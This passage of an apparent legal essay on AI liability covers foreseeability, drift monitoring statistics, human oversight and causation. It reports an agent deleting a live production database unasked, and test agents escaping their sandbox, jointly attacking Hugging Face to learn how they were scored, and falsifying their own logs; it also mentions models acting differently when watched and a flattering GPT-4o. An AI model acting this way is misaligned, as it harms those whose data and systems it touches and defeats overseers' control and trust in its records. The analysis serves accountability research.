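That argument is getting weaker. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) introduced a benchmark for skills that an agent saves after a success and later reuses unsafely, so a developer no longer has to invent a test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey from October, catalogues dozens of attacks, defences and benchmarks under headings such as memory, tools and workflow. Anyone who now releases an agent with a memory, as the hospital's scheduling company did, would struggle to show that nobody could have expected the memory to change the agent's behaviour.

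Published research can also help a defendant who relied on it, even if later research shows it was wrong. An authority that designed a test for punishment between pricing programs in 2021 was following the leading study, though evidence from 2026 casts doubt on it. A developer who trained a small model on insecure code in the summer of 2026 could cite Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that small models rarely became misaligned. That finding would not help a developer who used medical data, because the same paper reports the 42% rate in a fairly small model.

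A company's private knowledge also affects whether it could have foreseen a departure. When the testers told OpenAI that the new GPT-4o felt wrong, the company had a warning that no outsider had. Because developers see their systems' odd behaviour first, they may be able to foresee a departure months before anything about it is published. A claimant would then need the company's internal records to prove that the company could have foreseen it.

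As with the toy robot, it matters whether foreseeability is judged at the date of release or the date of the accident when agents stay in use for years. The scheduling company might have released its agent in early 2025, when few people had measured how memory affects an agent's behaviour. If the heart patient died in late 2026, the company would have had more than a year to read about the problem.

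## Can monitoring catch a departure in time?

A developer that did not foresee how its system would change can still limit the harm by noticing the change soon after it begins. How soon it can respond depends on the size of the change, how quickly people learn whether the system's outputs were right, and whether anyone has the authority to act on an alarm.

### How a monitor works

Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose a measure, establish its normal level, decide how far it may move before an alarm sounds, and name the person who must respond. Manufacturers have long checked their production lines this way. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to hospitals, using the example of a program that predicts dangerous falls in blood pressure.

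Even a sound program makes mistakes, and their number varies by chance from week to week. Statisticians call this common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from something new. For example, the hospital might change its guidelines for treating low blood pressure, so that a pattern the program relied on no longer holds. An alarm should respond only to special-cause variation, so the monitor needs a good record of how much the number of mistakes normally varies.

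In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) designed a way to monitor the rate of babies born in poor condition. They calculated normal rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and checked the births of 2005 against them. A hospital whose AI vendor released a new version last month has no comparable history for that version.

The error rate is the most direct measure, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A hospital can check a program's inputs immediately, for instance whether patients are getting older or scans are getting darker. These checks can reveal some kinds of drift, but they would miss an update that changed the program's answers while the patients stayed the same.

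### A running score

Sibanda and Sibanda used CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises after each error and falls slightly after each correct result. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of correct results can't offset later errors and hide a decline. An alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen threshold.

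new score = max(0, old score + w)

w = ln(p₁ / p₀) after an error

w = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) after a correct result

Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the rate the monitor should detect. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same weights for monitoring surgeons. If the normal rate is 5% and the hospital wants to detect a rate of 7%, each error adds 0.336 to the score and each correct result subtracts 0.021, so about 16 correct results cancel one error. At the normal rate there are 19 correct results for each error, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 7% there are about 13 for each error, so the score rises.

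A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For this example, the approximate averages are:

| Threshold | Cases between false alarms while the rate stays at 5% | Cases before the alarm after a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 580 |
| 4 | 17,000 | 830 |

For any given rate of false alarms, there is a minimum average delay that no detector can beat, however good its mathematics. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the change-detection method CUSUM to identify when a language model starts to make things up. CUSUM achieves the minimum delay, but only if its designer has the right probabilities for normal and faulty behaviour.

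### From 5% to 7%

A simpler test waits for a fixed number of cases and then compares the error rate with the normal one. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%. The number of cases it needs comes from a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US government's standards institute:

N = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

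The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The test needs about 820 cases, or about 870 with an optional correction. If the hospital learned every patient's true diagnosis immediately, the model would make about 16 extra errors before the test was complete.

Hospitals rarely learn that much. If they find out the truth for only one patient in 20, about 16,400 patients pass through before the test has the 820 cases it needs, and the model makes about 330 extra errors. At 10,000 patients every six months, that takes almost ten months. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of missing the rise. The test is also reliable only if the known cases are typical. If doctors follow up only the patients they are worried about, the error rate among those patients may not reflect the rate among everyone else.

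Smaller changes can do more harm in total because they take longer to detect. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the hospital needs about 3,100 known cases, which takes 62,000 patients, and the model makes roughly 620 extra errors in the meantime. Halving the rise nearly doubles the number of errors made before the hospital can expect to detect it.

Large changes in something visible are much easier to catch. Suppose 5% of the holiday agent's bookings are normally non-refundable, and the share jumps to 50% after the agent saves its note about the reseller. The company can see the terms of every booking as soon as the agent makes it. An alarm that sounds when two of any five bookings are non-refundable would meet the same standards as the hospital's test.

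An overall rise from 5% to 7% may also hide a large change for a small group. The error rate might have gone from 5% to 25% for a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for the rest. If the hospital tested that group separately, 16 known cases would be enough to detect the change. But it has to know which group to test, and each time it tests 20 groups this way, it can expect about one false alarm.

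### When the truth comes late or never

Some outcomes take months to appear. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor on a simulated mental-health program whose performance gradually declined. When the monitor received outcomes immediately, it raised the alarm soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a month late, it never raised the alarm during the simulation. That result owes much to the set-up, because the delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. It is more worrying that checks on the program's most important inputs also detected no change.

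Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If the blood pressure program gives a warning and a nurse acts on it, the patient's blood pressure may never fall. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) deals with this by monitoring only patients who received standard care, which works under certain assumptions about how doctors choose treatments. The method can monitor an algorithm that keeps changing, but it is least powerful when doctors' treatment decisions exclude from monitoring the patients for whom the algorithm has become much worse.

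Other methods try to detect failures without using true outcomes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between predictive models as a warning sign. The alarm is meant to sound only when performance has probably fallen, not when the patients have changed in harmless ways, and they report good results on a large hospital dataset. Disagreement is a useful prompt to investigate, but models trained on similar data can agree and still be wrong.

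### Updates that each pass a test

Drug regulators use the term "bio-creep" for the way small losses can add up over a series of approvals that each look acceptable. For example, each new drug may be approved because it is only slightly worse than the one before.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these and worsened neither by more than five percentage points.

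In one simulation, each proposed update made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Two consecutive updates therefore lowered both by 1.25 points. The researchers ran the 200-round simulation 50 times. When they tested each update only against the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Among 1,000 sick patients, the final program would miss 73 more than the original.

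The FDA's remedy, comparing every update with the original version, prevents this. But it showed a weakness in a second simulation, where the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better.

| How the policy tests each update | Final sensitivity when updates slowly worsen (starts at 78.8%) | Final sensitivity when they improve and worsen by turns (starts at 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
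| Against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Once a program has improved, an update that is much worse than the current version can still beat the original. A test against the original therefore stops the program from falling far below its starting level but doesn't protect later gains. The policy in the last row did well in both simulations. It also limited the total risk of bad approvals over many tests. Without such a limit, a developer that submits enough poor updates will eventually get one approved by luck.

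When every proposed update was a real improvement, this protection slowed approval. Average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the strictest policy, compared with 77.1% when updates had to beat only the latest version. The protection also failed when conditions changed so much that the better of two versions one month was the worse one later. Average sensitivity in that simulation was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the hospital had kept the original program. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, noting that the earlier safeguards assume an unchanging stream of data.

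Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic tests in between. That seems sensible for a diagnostic model updated a few times a year. An agent that writes itself 40 notes a day is in a worse position than any of the simulated programs in the table, because each note is a small, untested update.

### Evidence from hospitals

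In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor at two National Health Service trusts. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitor. They ran previously taken chest X-rays through two commercial AI products and used CUSUM to check whether the odds of a product reporting each finding, such as a particular lung abnormality, had doubled or halved. The monitor adjusted for patients' age and sex but did not require their true diagnoses. The researchers set the thresholds so that a false alarm would occur about 5% of the time.

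The products' outputs were mostly stable, with few alarms. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so the study did not test whether the monitor would catch a bad update. This monitor would also miss an update that fixed some errors and introduced others without changing how often the product reports a finding. The output results cover only one trust, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers went back for the other trust's data too late. An investigator looking into a slow departure could easily face the same problem.

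Recalls give some idea of how problems come to light in products already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same process. More than half were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, so validation might have caught some of these problems before sale.

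Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. For 22 of the 43, they found neither American reports of adverse events nor safety notices from manufacturers in 18 European countries. They searched by product name and may have missed some, but the public reporting systems seem to have contained no visible warning for about half the recalled devices. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used them.

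Neither study measures how long a fault lasted before somebody noticed it, because a fault may have been present from the first day or arrived with an update. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so a bad version that a company quietly replaced would not appear in their figures.

### No agreed alarm level

Hospitals have established ways of counting mistakes, but people disagree about what to count for the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines participants' comments with a review of 87 papers.

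Participants lacked the monitoring standards they wanted. They asked how to establish a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". So practitioners have no settled answer for at least three of the four decisions that a monitor requires, and the fourth, choosing a measure, was often difficult too. Records may also be scattered across several companies' computers, and monitoring agents during long tasks is expensive.

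Companies have little incentive to solve these problems alone. Rao and colleagues report complaints that developers gain little by disclosing incidents and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. They also warn that models may behave differently when monitored, as some do in tests. The NIST publication mainly documents the difficulties and does not set standards.

### The person who is supposed to notice

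Many organisations rely on a person to notice problems that statistical monitoring doesn't detect. But a doctor who checks 20 of the diagnostic model's results a day would see, on average, one error a day at the normal rate and 1.4 a day after the rise to 7%. Even a doctor who recognised every error would find it hard to tell that the error rate had risen.

People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet everyone followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route. In a related problem called vigilance decrement, people get worse at spotting rare faults the longer they watch a system that usually works. Htin's example is the 2021 crash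 of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had gone wrong.

The NHS trial looked for automation bias among eight people qualified to report on X-rays. Over three months, each accepted or rejected the AI's results for ten batches of 18 X-rays. Their rate of agreement with the AI stayed the same at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues think the rise suggests growing automation bias, but it might also mean that the readers had learned, correctly, that the product was usually right. The study had no true diagnoses to distinguish the two explanations. Still, a rise in agreement is worth investigating, especially if the product has just changed.

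Htin, a lawyer, argues that a duty to oversee AI can be impossible to fulfil. Suppose a hospital buys a program because it finds tumours in patterns of pixels that no human can see. A doctor who must verify its results by looking at the same image cannot do so. In Htin's view, a regulator that requires such a check is in effect requiring people to break the law.

This goes too far as a claim about negligence. Htin uses the Learned Hand test and acknowledges that, under it, omitting a precaution is not negligent if the burden of taking it is practically unlimited. The doctor may also have another way to check, such as ordering a biopsy. The argument is stronger against rules that require human oversight regardless of whether the person can provide it, and against employers who use a nominal overseer as a defence.

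The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the overseer's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers, the nearest worker in an automated system may take the blame and protect the company and its technology. Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

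The driver is an imperfect example, because watching television at the wheel is more than a lapse in concentration. But Uber chose a design that relied on one person paying attention for hours with almost nothing to do, and it could have expected lapses. Social workers who use risk scores for children have a stronger claim to sympathy. Htin explains that if they override a low score or follow a high one, they may be blamed however the case turns out. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also finds that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and urges the law to avoid scapegoating overseers.

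### Giving the overseer a job that a person can do

The usual reply is that poor design causes many of these failures, so better design can prevent them. Htin proposes that an organisation should count as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a high-risk system without fitting the task to human abilities. For example, a judge could write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and the system could prompt a second look if the two disagreed. Staff could practise with deliberately wrong outputs, as pilots practise for engine failures. The developer would have to supply a system that people can oversee, for instance by flagging uncertain outputs.

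A hospital could have a doctor read one scan in ten, chosen at random, before seeing the AI's answer. Doing this for every scan would use up much of the time the program was meant to save. The sample would keep doctors in practice and give the hospital a regular supply of independent readings. If a second specialist settled the disagreements and those answers were reliable, the hospital would have its 820 known cases after 8,200 patients and about 160 extra errors, instead of 330.

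The overseer also needs the power to stop the system. OpenAI's expert testers lacked this power when they doubted the flattering version of GPT-4o. Feng, Phillips and colleagues want hospitals to create units that monitor AI and can have a program revised or suspended. Such a unit would sometimes stop a program that was working properly. With the lower CUSUM threshold, full information and 20,000 patients a year, it would face three or four false alarms annually. People will use this power only if they can do so without punishment and the hospital has a fallback, such as the previous version of the model.

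An agent may take hundreds of actions before a person reads the first alert. Designers can make it pause automatically when it crosses a limit and wait for somebody to decide whether it should continue. The rule about critical patients would work this way in the scheduling agent. It is reasonable to ask a doctor to make that one specific decision, but not to watch every list all day for a change that nobody has described.

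## Can a harm be traced to someone's decision?

When monitoring fails and a system harms somebody, the injured person has to connect the harm to another person's conduct. Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which the claimant must show that the harm probably would not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. The claimant therefore has to compare actual events with hypothetical ones, and with a learning system even the actual events can be hard to establish.

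### Why the cause is hard to prove

Many people shape a single system. The hospital's scheduling agent runs on one company's language model inside another company's product, and it uses the hospital's records and follows its staff's instructions. If it postpones the wrong patient, the two companies, the hospital and its staff can each blame the others.

The system that caused the harm may also no longer exist. Agents overwrite their notes, vendors replace models, and hospitals delete old logs. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, so they may be gone by the time a patient learns of a missed cancer a year later.

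Rerunning the old version of a system can help a great deal if somebody kept it. Suppose a hospital carelessly updates its diagnostic model, and the new model makes 400 errors, 150 of them on patients whom the old model would have diagnosed correctly. A patient who knows only that the new model was wrong has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 150, and a civil court requires more than 50%. But if the hospital still has the old model and the patient's scan, it can run the model on the scan to see whether the patient is one of them.

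Agents are harder to rerun because they may act differently each time. Suppose investigators run the holiday-booking agent 1,000 times without its note about the reseller and 1,000 times with it. The agent makes a non-refundable booking 30 times without the note and 120 times with it. If the note never prevents such a booking, it accounts for 90 of the 120, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 75%. If the agent had made only 50 such bookings with the note, the chance would be 40%, and a customer would fail to prove causation even though the note had made the bad booking much more likely. The hotels' websites may also have changed since the original booking, so the reruns may test a different situation.

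An investigator needs at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | Whether the same system would do the same thing again |
| Everyone's instructions, and the agent's saved notes | Whether somebody asked for the harmful act or forbade it |
| The agent's permissions | Who made the act possible |
| Logs of its actions and the responses it received | The order of events, and when a person could have stepped in |
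| A history of updates to the model, tools and data | What changed before the harm, and who changed it |

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, announced that a coding agent had deleted the live database its customers relied on in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database.

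The model did this without being asked, and nobody can say exactly why. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. News reports treated the list as a confession, but a language model describing its earlier actions is generating new text, which may not match whatever produced those actions, so the logs are better evidence than the agent's explanation.

The human decisions are much easier to identify. According to Crane:

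1. PocketOS had created an access key for managing web addresses and left it in a file that the agent could read.
2. Railway had designed its keys so that this one could also delete stored data.
3. Railway allowed programs to delete a volume without any further confirmation.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too.
5. PocketOS's most recent separate backup was three months old.
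6. PocketOS let the agent act without a person approving each command, and Cursor's safeguards did not stop this one.

Crane had an interest in stressing his suppliers' mistakes, and a court would want to hear from the suppliers. But a different decision on the first, second, third or sixth point would probably have prevented the deletion, and a different one on the fourth or fifth would have made it far less serious. Railway later recovered the data. The "but for" test therefore identifies too many causes here. English courts are used to that problem. They can reduce a claimant's damages for its own carelessness and divide the rest among the defendants according to their responsibility, although the companies' contracts may limit what anyone can recover.

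### What METR could and could not establish

The break-in at Hugging Face involved far more agents and evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

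| Question | What they found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents took part? | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model. | Whether a few ran on other models |
| What had people told them to do? | Complete hacking exercises, each by one specified method | Whether training to cooperate made them follow other agents' requests |
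| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises | How training had produced this behaviour |
| Did they recognise that the attack was outside their task? | Yes, and they joined because they expected it to help the group | Whether they would have done something more harmful |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* followed OpenAI's first report in describing the agents as stealing solutions, but records later showed a different motive. METR found that many of the agents already believed their exercises were impossible, and the benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are. The agents were trying to get round a check on how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

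Whether the model had been released also mattered. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, refers to an experimental model that OpenAI "released". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Rules that apply only to products on the market might therefore not cover it.

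METR could not run that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. It did have about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. However, agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of these records. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. A more careful one would have been harder to spot, so a log that an agent can alter is much weaker evidence than one stored out of its reach.

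The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR did not catch the model lying, but acknowledges that the model made errors, often adopted the attackers' point of view, and could have misled the reviewers without their noticing.

OpenAI chose the dates that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* covered and could redact anything that was not already public. METR reports no important redactions beyond those it points out. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its editing, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter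 on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR established a good deal about what the agents did and why, but it did not examine whether OpenAI had been careless, which a court would ask in a negligence case. The public evidence on that comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

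An internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models were getting out of their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but the testing continued.

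OpenAI had not given these internal tests the same safeguards as its released models. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company also thought its usual monitoring would probably have flagged the agents' behaviour and let it step in sooner. This comes close to conceding the "but for" test of causation, at least for part of the attack.

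California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, misled the public about its safeguards, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details.

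*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit had already sued OpenAI, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control.

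No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 supports foreseeability only if many of the incidents came before the attack and OpenAI knew about them. The warnings in May and June are better evidence. Probably no one could have predicted from them that 700 agents would cooperate, but they made it foreseeable that an agent would get out and interfere with somebody else's computers. That should be enough to establish foreseeability if courts judge it by the kind of harm.

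Pusateri's reply may even help California on this point, since a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The reply is more useful to OpenAI on the question of whether it took reasonable care. If no lab knows how to contain such models reliably, OpenAI can argue that it did no worse than a reasonable developer would have. But that would not explain why it kept testing after the June alarm without using the monitoring it already had.

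California's case is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so even a clear victory might not settle how a court would treat a similar attack in a negligence case.

### When several causes combine

The "but for" test can fail when several causes contribute to one injury. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after years of breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinding machines whose extraction system his employer had failed to maintain, but the employer was not at fault for the rest. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the grinders. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because that dust had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning one that was more than negligible.

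The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies this doctrine to AI in its July 2026 statement. The doctrine would suit the chain of hospital systems in which one vendor's risk scores affect another vendor's ward monitor. Suppose a patient's infection worsens for 100 minutes before a nurse arrives. A careless change to the risk scores delays the alarm by 40 minutes, and an unavoidable emergency elsewhere keeps the nurse away for the other 60. If the damage builds up throughout the 100 minutes, the careless change contributes to it, even if nobody can tell whether the patient would have recovered with treatment 40 minutes earlier.

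The doctrine helps much less when the possible causes are alternatives. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of his sight. The hospital had mistakenly given him too much oxygen, which was one of several possible causes. The others were conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords held that adding another possible cause did not prove that it was the actual one, and ordered a new trial. A patient would face the same difficulty if either a careless update or a faulty scanner could have caused their tumour to be missed.

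Courts have relaxed this rule in rare cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and medical science could not identify whose fibres had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. Extending that exception to AI would be a large step, because proof is often missing there due to a deleted log rather than a limit of science. Keeping the log would be a better remedy, and European product liability law already lets courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

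None of this is needed to connect the agents with OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. Karnow's imagined air traffic system was hard to fit into the law partly because its many programs had different authors. OpenAI launched all 700 agents, so nobody has to prove which of them did the damage. If half of them had belonged to another developer, a court would have had to consider whether each group made a material contribution to the damage.

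### Mapping each party's share

Another proposal would organise the evidence without changing who can be liable. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest drawing a causal graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved in a harm. A court would use the graph to divide responsibility among developers, those who fine-tuned the model, deployers and users.

Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and could not supervise the copying, while the developer can point out that its product has many legitimate uses. They would examine three features of the AI system as indirect evidence about the people behind it: how it pursues goals (a stand-in for intent), how it predicts consequences (for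 foresight), and what safety measures it has (for the standard of care).

For the Hugging Face attack, such a graph would include the people who decided what training rewarded, those who chose the safeguards for the tests, and those who received the June alarm. This would make it harder to blame only the employee who missed an alert, the kind of scapegoating that Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes. But an arrow from one person to another shows only that the first influenced the second, not how strongly or whether anyone was careless, and an investigator can't draw it if the records are missing.

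Of the three features, safety measures are a good guide to human intent because people choose them. Goal-directed behaviour is a much worse guide. The agents attacked Hugging Face with great persistence, yet there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that the usual methods of tracing an act to a person fail for modern agents. An agent's behaviour is partly random, changes as it interacts with the user, and adapts to new contexts. For example, a person may ask for a climate report on the cost of cutting emissions, and the agent may shift the report's focus to the ethics of adapting to a warmer world. Human and machine contributions then become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them, which Mukherjee and Chang call "unmappability". In cases of harm, they would replace inquiries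 into causation with strict liability for the business concerned, or with schemes that pay compensation without proof of fault.

The two articles are less opposed than they look, because *Operational Agency* develops a cautious alternative that the earlier article identified. Still, a graph of causes is of little use if the causes cannot be separated.

The argument about entanglement is strongest for authorship, where the law depends on who contributed which part of a work. A negligence court asks the narrower question of whether a particular careless decision made a difference. A key without permission to delete data would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, regardless of how much Crane's instructions and the model each contributed to it.

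### How much of a gap is left?

Matthias's responsibility gap exists only when nobody had enough knowledge or control to be justly held responsible. The PocketOS case does not meet that condition. The agent did something nobody expected, but several people had decided what it could reach and what would happen if it made a mistake. Limiting what an access key can do is also an ordinary precaution that long predates AI agents.

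The Hugging Face attack gives somewhat more support to the idea of a gap. Nobody designed the agents' cooperation, METR's investigation did not cover how training produced it, and OpenAI has since shut down the model that could best have helped explain it. But OpenAI had received warnings and did not use all the safeguards it had. If it had received no warnings and used every safeguard, it would be hard to say who deserved blame. Responsibility within the company may still be hard to divide, but large organisations had that problem before AI.

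But these are favourable cases for tracing responsibility. Each agent crossed an obvious boundary, so the missing barrier is easy to identify, and the damage was dramatic enough that people preserved and published the evidence. A job applicant whom the retailer's updated tool ranked lower is in a much weaker position. The tool was supposed to rank applicants, so it exceeded no permission, and no alarm went off. To learn whether the update caused the lower ranking, the applicant would need the old version, the new version and the other applications. The retailer and its vendor hold all of these, and the applicant may never learn of the update.

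## Does liability make developers more careful?

Economists defend liability largely because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on how often the company pays and how much. A job applicant who never learns why an update to hiring software ranked them lower will not sue, so liability gives the vendor no reason to prevent that harm.

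### When monitoring is worth the money

Suppose a learning system has a 5% chance each year of changing in a way that causes €2 million of harm. Monitoring would cost its developer €40,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. Average harm would fall from €100,000 a year to €40,000, so monitoring would prevent €60,000 of harm for €40,000. But the developer compares the cost only with the money it expects to save for itself.

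| What the developer expects | What monitoring saves it each year | Will it monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | €60,000 | Yes |
| Courts excuse 60% of such harms as unforeseeable | €24,000 | No |
| It always has to pay, but has only €500,000 | €15,000 | No |

If courts excused just over a third of these harms, monitoring would be a bad investment for developers. Strict liability solves that problem, but a developer may still have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. A developer with €500,000 loses the same amount whether the harm is €500,000 or €2 million, so it ignores the extra €1.5 million when deciding how careful to be.

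The example assumes that every victim sues and that the developer knows these probabilities, cares only about average cost, and has neither insurance nor a reputation to protect. Its most doubtful assumption is that no court treats the missing monitoring as negligence in itself. Under the Learned Hand test, it is negligent to omit a €40,000 precaution that prevents €60,000 of harm. If courts applied the test and excused every developer that monitored, monitoring would save a solvent developer the full €100,000. But to win, a claimant would have to obtain these figures from the developer's files.

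Negligence law can work better than strict liability when a developer cannot pay in full. Under strict liability, a developer with €1 million would save 3% of that, or €30,000, by monitoring. This is less than monitoring costs, so it does not monitor. Under a negligence rule that excuses developers who monitor, it would save 5%, or €50,000, so it does. Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning against strict liability for catastrophic harm, and adds that a negligence rule gives a company's own lawyers a better argument for precautions. But even a negligence rule would not lead the developer with €500,000 to monitor, since it would save only €25,000.

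The figure of 60% is invented, and early AI lawsuits in America give little sign that developers expect to be excused so often. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself against a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions. When OpenAI was sued over a teenager's suicide, it answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. Developers may avoid arguing that the behaviour was unforeseeable because they expect juries to dislike it, and courts have decided too few of these cases to show how often that argument would succeed.

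### Harms too large to compensate

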